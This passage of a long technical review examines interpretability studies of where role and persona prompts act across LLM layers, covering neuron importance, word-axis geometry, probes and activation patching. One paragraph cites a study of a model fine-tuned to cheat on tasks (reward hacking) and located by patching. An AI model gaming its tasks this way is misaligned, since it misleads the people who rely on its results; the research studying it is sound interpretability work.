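Kang and colleagues plotted P(l) for the scientist, the scientific person and the artist. In the early layers, the totals were lower with a role than without one. In the later layers the curves diverged, most in the final layer. They suggest that a role may make the words of the prompt less ambiguous, so that less processing is needed in the early layers, and that the late divergence may reflect a role in "decision-making and response formulation". They say that personas "could have a greater influence on high-level reasoning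 and knowledge recall" than on basic language processing, and that this needs further investigation. The paper's conclusion is a little bolder and refers simply to knowledge retrieval.

The measure itself does not distinguish recall from word processing. Kang and colleagues take the label for the early layers from DoLa, and the link to knowledge from earlier work that treats MLPs as key-value memories. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recounts that this earlier work found neurons that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a", and then shift the probabilities of the next token. Such a neuron could just as well help to choose a phrasing as a fact. Kang and colleagues used only exam questions. To separate recall from word processing, they would also have needed a task that uses the same words but requires no recall,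 such as copying an answer already given in the prompt.

### What a layer's total can miss

P can be zero even when a role changes a layer's output. In a layer with two neurons whose output weights both have length 1, the importances might be 3 and 1 without a role, and 1 and 3 with one. The total is 4 in both cases, so P = ln 4 − ln 4 = 0. But if the output weights are perpendicular and both activations are positive, the layer's output has moved from (3, 1) to (1, 3), a distance of 2.83 for a vector of length 3.16. If the first neuron raises the probability of "Golgi" and the second that of "nucleus", the layer now favours a different answer.

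P can also be nonzero when the mixture of the two neurons stays the same. For example, a change from (3, 1) to (6, 2) gives P = ln 2, or about 0.69. P also doesn't depend on sign, so if an activation flips from 3 to −3, the neuron's contribution reverses but its importance doesn't change. P could therefore be near zero in the middle layers even if a role changes them, and large in the last layer even if that layer is doing nothing new.

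Kang and colleagues also computed the Euclidean distance between the full lists of neuron importances under two prompts, which would detect the swap in the two-neuron example. The prompt with no role was further from every persona than the personas were from one another, and it was furthest from the artist. But they report only one distance for each pair of prompts, which doesn't show which layers differ. Computing the distance for each layer and dividing it by the layer's total would have been a better test of the late-layer claim.

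Other measurements of the same model point to the middle layers. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) counted neurons tied to personality in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Of the eight layers it sampled for illustration, the middle ones had the most. *Role-Sensitive Neurons* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last prompt token under an expert and a non-expert role, using questions where the role changed the answer. The two residual streams were highly correlated in layers 1 to 10 and differed most in layers 11 to 19 of 32.

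Huang, Hsu and colleagues also intervened in those middle layers. In each layer, they took the 0.5% of vector entries that differed most between the roles, multiplied the differences by four and added them to the model's activations under the non-expert role. The share of questions on which the model chose "I am not sure" fell from 44.8% to 3.7%. They did not look for the largest change in total MLP activity, so their result and the curve from Kang and colleagues can both be correct. But only the intervention shows that activity at a given depth changes what the model does.

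Kang and colleagues did no patching and deactivated no neurons. Zhao and colleagues, whose measure they used, deactivated the neurons that it identified as consistently important for a language. In Vicuna-7B, deactivating about 0.13% of all neurons this way lowered the average score for summaries in four languages from 26.6 to 0.4, while deactivating the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. A similar test on roles would deactivate the late-layer neurons that change most between "scientist" and "artist", and check whether the model then answers differently or only stops mentioning its role.

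### Prompt length and token position

For each persona, Kang and colleagues measured activations on the role text together with the question. The comparison prompt had no role text, so it was shorter, and they don't mention adding a neutral sentence to match the length. They also don't say which token positions they used or how they combined them. The length difference and the handling of token positions could both affect the curve.

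The formula from Zhao and colleagues sums over all tokens t in the sequence, so a neuron's importance is ‖w_k‖ × √(Σ h_{t,k}²), and each extra token can only increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a role lengthens the prompt from 150 to 180 tokens and that activations are about as large on the new tokens as on the old ones. Then P rises by ½ ln(180/150), or about 0.09, in every layer, regardless of the role's content. If Kang and colleagues applied the formula in this form, this increase would hide part of the drop in the early layers, so the true drop could be larger than it appears. The late effect could be smaller than it appears if it is a rise, or larger if it is a drop.

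Averaging over tokens would remove that bias but introduce another. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that the marker at the start of every text produces enormous activations in the MLP of layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. The marker comes before the role text, so its activations are the same with and without a role, but in a longer prompt the average spreads them over more tokens. In the extreme case where the marker supplies nearly all of layer 2's total, going from 150 to 180 tokens gives P = ln(150/180), or about −0.18, which would look just like a role that reduces early processing. This effect could not explain a drop across all the early layers, because the huge activations arise only in layer 2, but it could distort the early part of the curve, which is needed for the comparison with the late layers.

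Neither problem affects a comparison between two professions. "You are a scientist" and "You are an artist" have almost the same length, so a difference between their curves must come from the role. The missing error bars matter more for this comparison. Kang and colleagues give standard deviations for their accuracy scores but none for the layer curve, so it is hard to tell whether the scientist and artist curves differ by more than the curves for two wordings of the same role would.

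### The final layer and the words "As an artist"

The divergence is greatest in the final layer, where a role is least likely to alter recall. That layer's MLP acts after the last attention step, so later tokens cannot read its output, which goes straight to the output head and affects only the prediction of the next token. Within the question, the user has already written that token, so a difference between roles there does not affect the answer.

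At the last prompt token, the final layer affects only the first word of the response. Kang and colleagues asked the model to show its work, so the answer letter came at the end of a long response. The first word is more likely to be "As" or "To" than a word about biology.

Llama-3-8B's tendency to start answers by stating its role therefore offers a simple rival explanation. Across the three subjects, it did this in 64 to 78% of answers as an artist, 19 to 43% as a scientist and 4 to 14% as a scientific person. Without a role prompt, it has no role to state. The last layer would then differ between prompts because the opening words differ, even if the model recalls the same facts afterward. This explanation fits the small changes in Llama-3-8B's accuracy better than a large change in recall does.

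Research on late layers in general also fits. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained corrected early-exit readouts for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and divided the layers into three phases by how the readouts changed with depth. In the last phase, which covers about a fifth of the layers on average, large updates in a few directions put the winning token into the form that the output head reads. Lad and colleagues similarly propose that the last layer sharpens the choice of the next token by removing features that are no longer needed. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues conclude that the whole second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction. None of these studies used role prompts, and their results don't rule out a late effect on facts, because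 the last layers also have to produce the words that state a fact.

Zhao and colleagues also place recall earlier. In their account, the MLPs of the intermediate layers supply knowledge, and the final layers put the answer into the user's language. Their evidence for the last step is modest. Switching off language-specific neurons in the final layers lowered the scores for non-English summaries by 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, and left English about the same. Still, Zhao and colleagues devised the measure, and by their reading a difference in the final layer would concern how the model phrases its answer.

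The opening-words explanation depends on how Kang and colleagues combined the token positions. If they used only the last prompt token, the explanation could account for much of the divergence. If they pooled all positions, the last token would be one of a hundred or more and would carry little weight, and most of the final-layer difference would come from positions where a difference in that layer cannot influence the answer. The divergence would not be good evidence about recall in either case.

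Comparing roles that the model states at different rates would help show whether opening words drive the divergence. In biology, 77% of Llama-3-8B's answers state the role when it is a biologist, but only 14% do when it is a scientific person, although both roles suit the subject and their scores are close (75.3% and 73.8%). If opening words drive the divergence, it should be much larger for the biologist. Supplying the same opening under every role, as in the proposed layer-contrast test, would remove the difference in opening words. If a late-layer difference still remained just before a fact appears in the answer, it would be much better evidence that roles affect recall.

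### What the measurements support

The neuron results support the narrower claim that adding a role to Llama-3-8B-Instruct changes the total activity of its MLPs, with a decrease in the early layers and the largest change in the last one. So even on this measure, the role affects early layers. Kang and colleagues also find a slight variation in the overall distances, which they say may mean that the model processes "scientist" and "scientific person" slightly differently.

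A role's effect on exam scores varies greatly between models. Kang and colleagues did not check whether the questions on which the late layers changed most were also those on which Llama-3-8B changed its answer.

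## Studies that find role differences growing with depth

The neuron study compared how active each layer was in a single model. Other researchers have compared activation vectors under different roles or personalities, and most found that the vectors move further apart with depth. The most detailed of these studies, *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), tested whether a model that answers as a liberal or a conservative also differs in how it internally relates words to one another.

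### How political roles rearrange words

Their role prompts were "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They compared these with an empty system prompt and with "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and repeated the analysis on seven other instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

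Under each system prompt, they put 9,493 common words into five short requests, such as a request to define the word. They recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token and averaged it over the five requests, which gave each word one vector h per role and layer. From these vectors they built 33 axes of meaning, such as good–bad and soft–hard. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of opposites:

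a = (1/10) Σ [h(positive word) − h(negative word)]

For the good–bad axis, one pair might be "great" and "terrible". They built a separate set of axes for each role, then used cosines to compare words with axes and axes with one another. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This design avoids two problems with simpler comparisons. First, the cosine ignores length, so a difference cannot arise just because vectors grow longer with depth. Second, if a role shifted every word's vector by the same amount s, the shift would cancel, because (h(good) + s) − (h(bad) + s) = h(good) − h(bad). If the model prepares the same opening phrase for every word, such as "As a conservative", the effect of that phrase should largely cancel too. An axis changes only if the role affects some words differently from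 others.

The axes also track human associations fairly well. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared the positions of 360 words on 32 such axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, without a role prompt, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 across axes.

With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B (r = .02). The assistant prompt produced a weak link (r = .21). Under the liberal role, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = .75), and under the conservative role, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (r = .79). The angle between the axes also changed, with a cosine between "liberal" and "good" of .39 under the liberal role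 and −.47 under the conservative role. Less obvious relations changed too. The cosine between "hard" and "good" was .29 under the conservative role and close to zero under the liberal role.

Kozlowski and colleagues also examined seven depths, from layer 5 to layer 29 of 32. In the earliest layers, the link between the political and moral axes was weak and about the same under every prompt. The opposite correlations appeared by roughly half depth and then strengthened, becoming strongest in the last third of the model.

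Other models changed similarly. For each model, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the axis cosines under the conservative role from those under the liberal role, which gave 528 differences, one for each pair of axes. At 75% depth, these differences correlated at .84 on average across the 28 pairs of models. They also correlated at .64 on average with the differences between two simple word-vector models that the team had trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The eight language models come from four families, so a shared quirk of the Llama family could not explain the agreement among them.

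### From word geometry to the model's judgments

Kozlowski and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, to test whether the rearranged vectors influence what the model writes. For example, they asked the model whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". At layer 24, they pushed the last prompt token's vector along a different axis, such as soft–hard, by a third of its length. If "soft" and "good" align under a role, a push towards "soft" should make the answer "good" more likely.

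The alignments under a role predicted the side effects under the same role, with correlations of .59 for the liberal and .74 for the conservative. Alignments from the opposite role predicted them less well (.44 and .57), but still well enough to suggest that the two roles share much of the structure. Where the roles differed in alignment, they also tended to differ in side effects (r = .69). The geometry at layer 24 is therefore relevant to the model's answers, but the team steered this model only at that layer, so the result does not show that late layers matter more than earlier ones.

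The roles also changed probe readings. Without a role, the team trained probes on uncontroversial material: true and false statements from Wikipedia articles, and pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions. They applied the same probes to contested statements. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no role, 98% under the liberal role, and well below 50% under the conservative role. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probe types from 3 to 21% under the liberal role and from 67 to 97% under the conservative role.

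Across the eight models, the gap between roles was near zero in the early layers and emerged at 40 to 50% depth. One probe on Gemma 3 4B moved in the wrong direction for conservative claims. The depth at which the gap emerged is limited evidence, because a probe can show a slanted reading of truth only in layers where it can read truth at all. The same limit applies to the role-play conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

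### Personalities and persona statements

In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) instructed 11 open models to answer questions as someone neurotic, extraverted or agreeable. At every layer of each model, they trained a linear probe to identify the assigned personality from the activations at the final token. They report how much the activations reduce the probe's uncertainty, which can hardly exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, with three equally common labels.

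In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, this score averaged 0.42 in layers 0 to 3, 0.88 in layers 4 to 7, 1.04 in layers 8 to 11 and 1.10 in layers 12 to 15, and then stayed at that level. Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers. But in layers 4 to 7, which belong to the early third in all 11 models, the average score was already between 63 and 89% of the maximum. The plateau that follows is also hard to interpret, because a probe that already identifies the personality almost perfectly cannot register further separation. The instruction also named the personality, so the probe may partly be detecting a copy of that word that attention has brought to the final token.

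*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions trained to have different personalities. The "vectors" are differences in weights, not activations. On a personality questionnaire, the cosine similarity between the original model's activations and those of the trained versions fell steadily with depth, with larger drops after layer 16 of 32. The activations hardly differed on school mathematics problems, so the decline was not a general effect of the extra training. When the original model received a personality prompt instead, its activations stayed close to those of the trained model, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 in every layer. This makes the comparison relevant to role prompts, but training can change the weights of every layer, so a prompt alone might produce a different pattern across layers.

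*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest wording, reporting large differences between personas "only within the final third of the decoder layers". The study gave three 32-layer models statements that a certain kind of person would or would not agree with, such as "I believe strongly in family values and traditions", and compared the activations at the last token of each statement. It used no role prompts, so its results concern how a model represents an opinion in its input.

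The late-layer result also depends on the measure. Cintas and colleagues reduced the activations to a few main dimensions and measured both the distance between the two groups of statements and a silhouette score, which takes account of how spread out each group is. A score near 1 means well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlap. The results for agreeableness were as follows:

| Model | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
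|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.40 | 27.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Granite-7B-Instruct | 0.29 | 17.62 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.11 | 5.40 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

In Mistral, the distance rose while the separation got worse, and the same happened for all 14 personas in the study. Some of the rise in distance must come from the growing length of the vectors. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which would multiply a distance by 3.7 over 30 layers. The rate differs between models, but at that rate longer vectors would explain only a small part of the 68-fold rise in distance in Llama 3.

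Llama 3 provides the strongest evidence here for late-layer differences, because its silhouette scores rise for all 14 personas. However, the distance at layer 31 is oddly similar across personas, between 26.8 and 28.2 for all of them, from extraversion to moral nihilism. It should vary more if it measured the content of each persona, so something that the sets of statements have in common may account for part of the distance.

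Two further studies support a gradual change. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that vectors for different kinds of user in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B Chat reflect the form of the persona text in early layers and its meaning in mid-to-late ones. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used real role prompts on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-IT, which answered as itself or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. They broke down the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which express each vector as a combination of a few learned features that are often easy to interpret. Of the features they selected, the assistant and the four personas shared 24 at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and only 9 at layer 22, although about twice as many were available at the later layers. Features for tone and for a persona's subject matter,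 such as teaching or dogs, were rare at layer 9 and common at layers 17 and 22.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared prompts expressing attitudes with matched controls at five depths. It did not find that differences grew with depth, and it found no pattern common to its Qwen, Phi and Gemma models.

### How an early effect can peak late

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference between roles can build up over many layers. When the same question is asked under two roles, each question token has the same word embedding, so the difference between its two vectors starts at zero. Each layer then adds the difference between its outputs under the two roles, and the difference after the last layer is the sum of these per-layer differences.

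A layer can contribute to this sum in two ways. Its attention heads may attend to the role text, or to other tokens that the role has already changed. Or the layer may only be responding to the gap already present in its input, in which case the role has no new influence there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the role affects a token only at layer 8 of 32, where it creates a gap of length 1, and that each later layer enlarges the gap by 10%. The gap is then 4.6 after layer 24 and 9.8 after layer 32. A plot of distance by layer would peak at the last layer, although the role acted on that token only at layer 8, in the first third of the network.

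Small changes in angle can add up across layers in the same way. Suppose the liberal–conservative axis starts at right angles to the good–bad axis, and each of eight layers adds to it a twentieth of its original length in the direction of "good". The cosine between the two axes then reaches 0.37, even though no single layer made a large change. This is close to the 0.39 that Kozlowski and colleagues measured under the liberal role.

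A difference between roles doesn't automatically grow with depth, though. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found strong continuity in the residual stream from one layer to the next, so an early difference may well persist. But if later layers only added longer vectors common to both roles, the difference would shrink relative to the total. When the cosine between roles falls with depth, later layers must therefore be producing different outputs for the two roles. The cosine doesn't show whether those layers are drawing on the role prompt again or building on a difference from earlier layers.

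Danilov and colleagues found that their personas differed most at layer 22, but two features that distinguish immersed role-play from the assistant's ordinary voice were already present at layer 9. One of them was active in 7.7% of ordinary assistant samples and in 91 to 100% of the samples for each persona. When the researchers suppressed both features, the model often went back to sounding like an assistant describing a character. They also changed features of this kind at layer 9 and measured how far this moved the activations between assistant and persona. The effect relative to random features peaked around layer 20. In preliminary tests, steering at layer 29 had little effect on the text, perhaps because few layers remained.

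A swap of stored keys and values makes the same difficulty visible from the other side. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (2026), replacing the cache in layers 9 to 20 gave a persona reading of 3.83 at layer 28, and replacing it in layers 21 to 31 gave 4.09. The difference is within the margin of error. A strong reading at layer 28 is therefore compatible with a role that enters through the middle layers or through the late ones. (Replacing the cache in the early layers did not produce a comparably strong reading.)

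Accumulation probably doesn't fully explain every depth profile. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared how directions for persona traits change from layer to layer with how activations on general text change. In its Llama model, the trait directions shifted sharply at layers where the general activations showed no significant shift. Something specific to personas therefore happens at those layers, but it may be a response to earlier processing. For example, Poonia and Jain (2025) report in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* that early MLPs enrich the persona tokens before attention in the middle layers uses them.

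An experiment could separate the two by blocking all later tokens from attending to the role text above a chosen layer. It would also have to stop them from getting information about the role indirectly, through other tokens that the role text had already changed. If the gap still grew above that layer, the upper layers would be amplifying what they had received.

### Changed meanings and unchanged facts

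Kozlowski and colleagues measured each word at the last prompt token, some distance after the word itself. Before the first layer, the vector there is the same for all 9,493 words. It can differ between words only after attention has brought information about them forward, so a role-specific arrangement of words cannot appear there any sooner. The lack of such an arrangement in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that roles do not affect early word processing.

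The word's own tokens would be a better place to look. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found axes in the token embeddings that match human ratings, before any layer has acted. A role prompt could start to alter those associations as soon as attention connects the word to the role text. At layer 24, Kozlowski and colleagues also tried averaging over all tokens after the system prompt. The differences between roles followed almost the same pattern (r = .95) but were about half as large, so the effect is not confined to the last token, although it is strongest there. They do not report the same check for the early layers.

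The two political roles changed the model's associations and judgments, such as whether liberal things are good or whether hardness is a virtue. These changes are also hard to classify as either word processing or fact retrieval, because they go beyond identifying a word or its grammar but don't involve facts like the capital of a country. Under both roles, the model still treated "lawyer" and "attorney" as near-synonyms, and kind–cruel stayed close to good–bad.

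The probes allow a more direct comparison with facts because they were also tested on uncontroversial statements, such as a true one calling *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and a false one calling it a romantic comedy. Without a role, the three types of truth probe in Llama 3.1 8B were 94 to 99% accurate on these statements. Accuracy stayed high under both political roles, except that a probe built on eight sparse-autoencoder features fell from 97 to 88% under the conservative role. So the roles that reversed readings on contested claims left most readings on ordinary facts unchanged at the depths where the probes worked. However, the model only had to recognise these facts in a statement it was given. A role could still affect its ability to produce "Golgi apparatus" from memory without changing how it represents a true sentence.

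## Evidence that early layers do the decisive work

The strongest case against the late-layer view comes from Poonia and Jain, who used activation patching on three small instruction-tuned models and traced much of the role's influence to the first few MLPs. Patching is better suited to finding where a role takes effect than measuring the distance between activations, which can't show this. A gap between roles that is largest in the last layer may have started much earlier.

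### Sixteen kinds of student

Poonia and Jain tested Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which have 28 each. The models answered all 14,042 MMLU questions under system prompts such as "You are a good student." In place of "good", the prompts used 16 identities: four races or nationalities (such as "Asian" and "British"), four colours (such as "White" and "Yellow"), four positive attributes and four negative ones. A neutral version used "helpful". Every prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the next token was an answer letter. The model could not refuse or begin with "As an artist", which removes much of what made the exam scores in the neuron study hard to interpret.

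For the patching, they formed ten pairs of identities, such as good–bad and White–Black. Each identity is a single token, so the two prompts in a pair line up exactly. (In four pairs, such as Asian–Yellow, "an" also changes to "a".)

Another technique adds random noise to a word's vector instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect of the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. Swapping one ordinary word for another was therefore a sound choice, though it creates a different problem, discussed below.

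### One patch, step by step

Take a question that the model answers correctly as a good student and wrongly as a bad one. A single patch needs three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the "good student" prompt and saves the output of one component, such as the MLP in layer 1.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the "bad student" prompt and records the logits of the four letters, which are their scores before the softmax.
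3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the "bad student" prompt again but replaces that component's output with the saved one. All later layers then work from the altered residual stream.

Poonia and Jain measure the result by the relative change in the correct letter's logit:

Δ = [l(patched) − l(corrupted)] − [μ(patched) − μ(corrupted)]

Here l is the logit of the correct letter and μ is the mean logit of all four letters. With invented numbers, and A as the correct answer, a patch might look like this:

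| Run | A | B | C | D | Mean | A minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (good student) | 18.4 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 17.55 | 0.85 |
| Corrupted (bad student) | 18.0 | 18.2 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 17.50 | 0.50 |
| Patched | 18.3 | 18.1 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 17.55 | 0.75 |

The logit of A rises by 0.3 and the mean logit by 0.05, so Δ is 0.25, and A overtakes B. A patch that raised the logits of all four letters equally would score zero, but one that only lowered the logits of the wrong letters would still score above zero.

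In this example, the full difference between the two roles is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35, so the patch recovers 71% of it. Zhang and Nanda always divide by the full difference. Poonia and Jain do not, so their scores can rank the layers but don't show what share of the role's effect a layer carries. A pair of near-synonyms will also score low in every layer, as good–sharp did.

### From early MLPs to later attention

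When Poonia and Jain patched all token positions in the 1B model, the MLPs in layers 1–3 and the attention in layers 9–11 had consistently larger effects than other layers. Layers 1–3 could be the first three layers or the second to fourth, because they number attention heads from layer 0. They call layers 9–11 the middle, but in a 16-layer model these are on the border between the middle and last thirds. The 3B model gave similar results. In Qwen, the 18th MLP and the first attention layer also had large effects, which the study doesn't explain.

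They then patched the MLPs only at the identity token. For the first MLP, this had nearly the same effect as patching every position. From the next layer on, the effect dropped quickly.

To separate direct from indirect effects, they took the final residual stream of the corrupted run, subtracted a component's output, and added that component's output from the clean run. This swap doesn't change the input to any later layer, so any change in the logits is the component's direct effect. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. For example, if an ordinary patch gives Δ = 0.25 and the swap at the end gives 0.02, the indirect effect is 0.23. Only MLPs near the end of the network had any direct effect.

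The architecture rules out a direct effect from the identity token. An MLP's output at "good" can reach the last prompt token, where the answer forms, only through attention. An early MLP could have a direct effect only through its output at the last token, and only if attention had already moved information about the role there.

The attention heads provide better evidence of a link between the two stages. Poonia and Jain identified 12 heads with large effects, eight that raised the correct answer and four that lowered it. Several of them, including head 25 in layers 9 and 10, attended more to racial identities than to other kinds of identity. When the researchers replaced early MLP outputs in an "Asian" run with those from a "good" run, these heads attended much less to the identity token, even when the replacement covered only that token.

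Together, these results suggest that the first MLPs turn the role word into a richer representation, attention heads in later layers carry it to the position where the answer forms, and the last MLPs adjust the scores of the answer letters. This is compatible with the late activity that Kang and colleagues measured, because late layers could change a great deal in response to the role even if its influence began earlier.

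The attention in layers 9–11 may not be specific to roles, though. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in the same 1B model, attention at the last token around layer 10 was critical for recognising emotions in a text. Attention in these layers may bring many kinds of information to the last token.

### A difference that starts at one word

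Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the identity token, so every later difference comes from that token. An early patch there therefore has a large advantage over a later one. By layer 8, attention may have spread the difference to many other tokens, and a patch to one MLP replaces only a small part of it.

The result was not quite guaranteed, because the patch replaces only what the MLP adds. The embedding of "bad" stays in the residual stream, where later layers could still read it. Other research suggests that later layers mostly read the MLP's output, regardless of the task. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) describes the first MLP of GPT-2 Small as an "extended embedding" that later layers use instead of the word's own embedding. For much the same reason, Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects they found in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL.

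Experiments without role prompts show the same pattern. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) patched an ordinary transformer on sentences such as "The nurse said that", where swapping the occupation changes the pronoun the model predicts next. Replacing the layer-1 MLP's output moved the model 94% of the way to the other pronoun. In a task about a war's start and end years, the figure was 95%. If the first MLP matters this much without a role prompt, its importance for "good student" is weak evidence about roles in particular.

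In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, whether a goal was short-term or long-term. They patched between prompts with different goals, such as cooking dinner for the family and becoming a top chef. Patching the first layer had very large effects, but they attributed these to "embedding-level differences" between the prompts and left that layer out of their claims about location. Under the same rule, Poonia and Jain would exclude most of the effect they found at the identity token, and the attention in layers 9–11 would become their main result.

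Which token position researchers patch also largely determines the depth at which an effect appears. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the residual stream at only the last token, layers 0 to 19 had no effect, and recovery of the right answer rose from under 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27. In early layers, the patches that worked were at the words of the goal. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the same shift in OLMo-2-13B for sentences that differ in a job word such as "linguist". *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) patched only the last token, partly because its prompts with and without identity cues could differ in length. That design would miss an early effect at the identity word. An early effect in one study and a late effect in another may therefore be two stages of the same process.

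*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) removed the difference in wording by giving the same input to Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned to cheat on tasks (known as reward hacking). Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's reduced the cheating when done in roughly layers 11 to 19 of 36, but not in layers 0 to 8 or from layer 20 on. So the early effect disappeared when both runs used the same words. This doesn't show that early layers are unimportant for role prompts, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and later fine-tuned layers could rebuild the behaviour after early activations are replaced.

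Research on gender-associated wording mildly supports the view that early layers do the decisive work. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 1,034 pairs of prompts in a 28-layer model, and layers 0 to 7 changed the output most, with a mean KL divergence of 6.4 to 6.6. However, the effect declined only gradually with depth and was still 5.4 at layer 22. If the early layers were decisive, it would probably fall more steeply.

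### Near ties and tiny shifts

The role effects that Poonia and Jain tried to explain are very small. On average, the probability of the correct letter was 0.27 percentage points lower for students with negative attributes than for those with positive ones. With so many questions, the difference is statistically clear (p < 0.001), but it has almost no practical importance. Their counts for the 1B model imply that all 13 identities used in the patching, including "helpful", scored between 50.0 and 50.6%.

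For each pair, they patched only the questions that the first identity answered correctly and the second answered wrongly. These made up between 0.5 and 2.1% of the exam, and nearly as many questions usually went the other way:

| Pair | Only the first is right | Only the second is right |
|---|---|---|
| helpful–White | 300 | 246 |
| good–bad | 272 | 245 |
| Indian–Brown | 203 | 203 |
| good–sharp | 71 | 72 |

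This selection makes sense for locating an effect, because patching can only restore a difference that exists. But the results then come from questions on which the model probably gave competing answers nearly equal probability. A small influence from any source can change the answer to such questions, and it may act through a different pathway in the model than a strong role effect would.

The selection also undermines one of the study's conclusions. Poonia and Jain found that activations from the neutral prompt improved the model's answers when it was prompted as an Asian or White student, and inferred that the patched components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But they had chosen questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral prompt and incorrectly with the other identity, so activations from the neutral prompt were likely to help. The model answered 262 questions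 correctly only with "helpful" and 227 only with "Asian". Had they patched the 227, the same activations would probably have made the answers worse.

Small effects are also hard to locate reliably, because a layer can easily look important by chance. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave the 32-layer Mistral-7B identities such as a young Democrat and compared its predictions with real survey answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani then patched all the attention heads at the identity token, one layer at a time, for six kinds of identity. The largest effects for each kind fell between layers 8 and 15, or at layer 1, but none was reliable after correcting for the search over 32 layers. A separate test of layer 11, chosen in advance, held up for one kind, which combined race and political ideology. Robbani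 patched attention and not MLPs, so these results don't contradict the early-MLP result. Poonia and Jain report no correction for searching over layers, but their main pattern is unlikely to be due to chance because it held across ten pairs and, for the most part, three models.

### Reading the role and reading the question

The evidence still supports the claim that a one-word role influences the answer through an enriched representation of that word, which the first MLP produces and later attention uses. This rules out any version of the late-layer view in which early layers play no part in role effects.

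This evidence does not rule out Kang and colleagues' proposal that roles have little influence on basic language processing. In the patching experiments, the first MLP had nearly its full effect at the identity token alone, where it was processing the word "good" in "good student". Its output at the words of the question contributed almost nothing. A model that processes "Golgi apparatus" the same way under every role would also give this result. The results for the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 are less clear. These MLPs mattered when patched at all positions but much less when patched only at the identity token, so some of their effect must come from other tokens, which could be the neighbouring word "student" or the question itself. Patching those positions separately would show which tokens matter.

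The experiments also leave open whether the role goes on to change factual recall. The measured effect of patching the first MLP includes everything that later layers do with its output. If "bad student" caused a late layer to retrieve the wrong fact, the effect would be attributed to the first MLP, just as it would if the role only shifted the model's preference between letters. Patching also can't detect parts of the model that work identically in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a question about which country someone leads. The swap reveals which parts handle the two names, but not which parts make the answer a country. Patching would likewise miss components in any layer that recall biology equally well for good and bad students.

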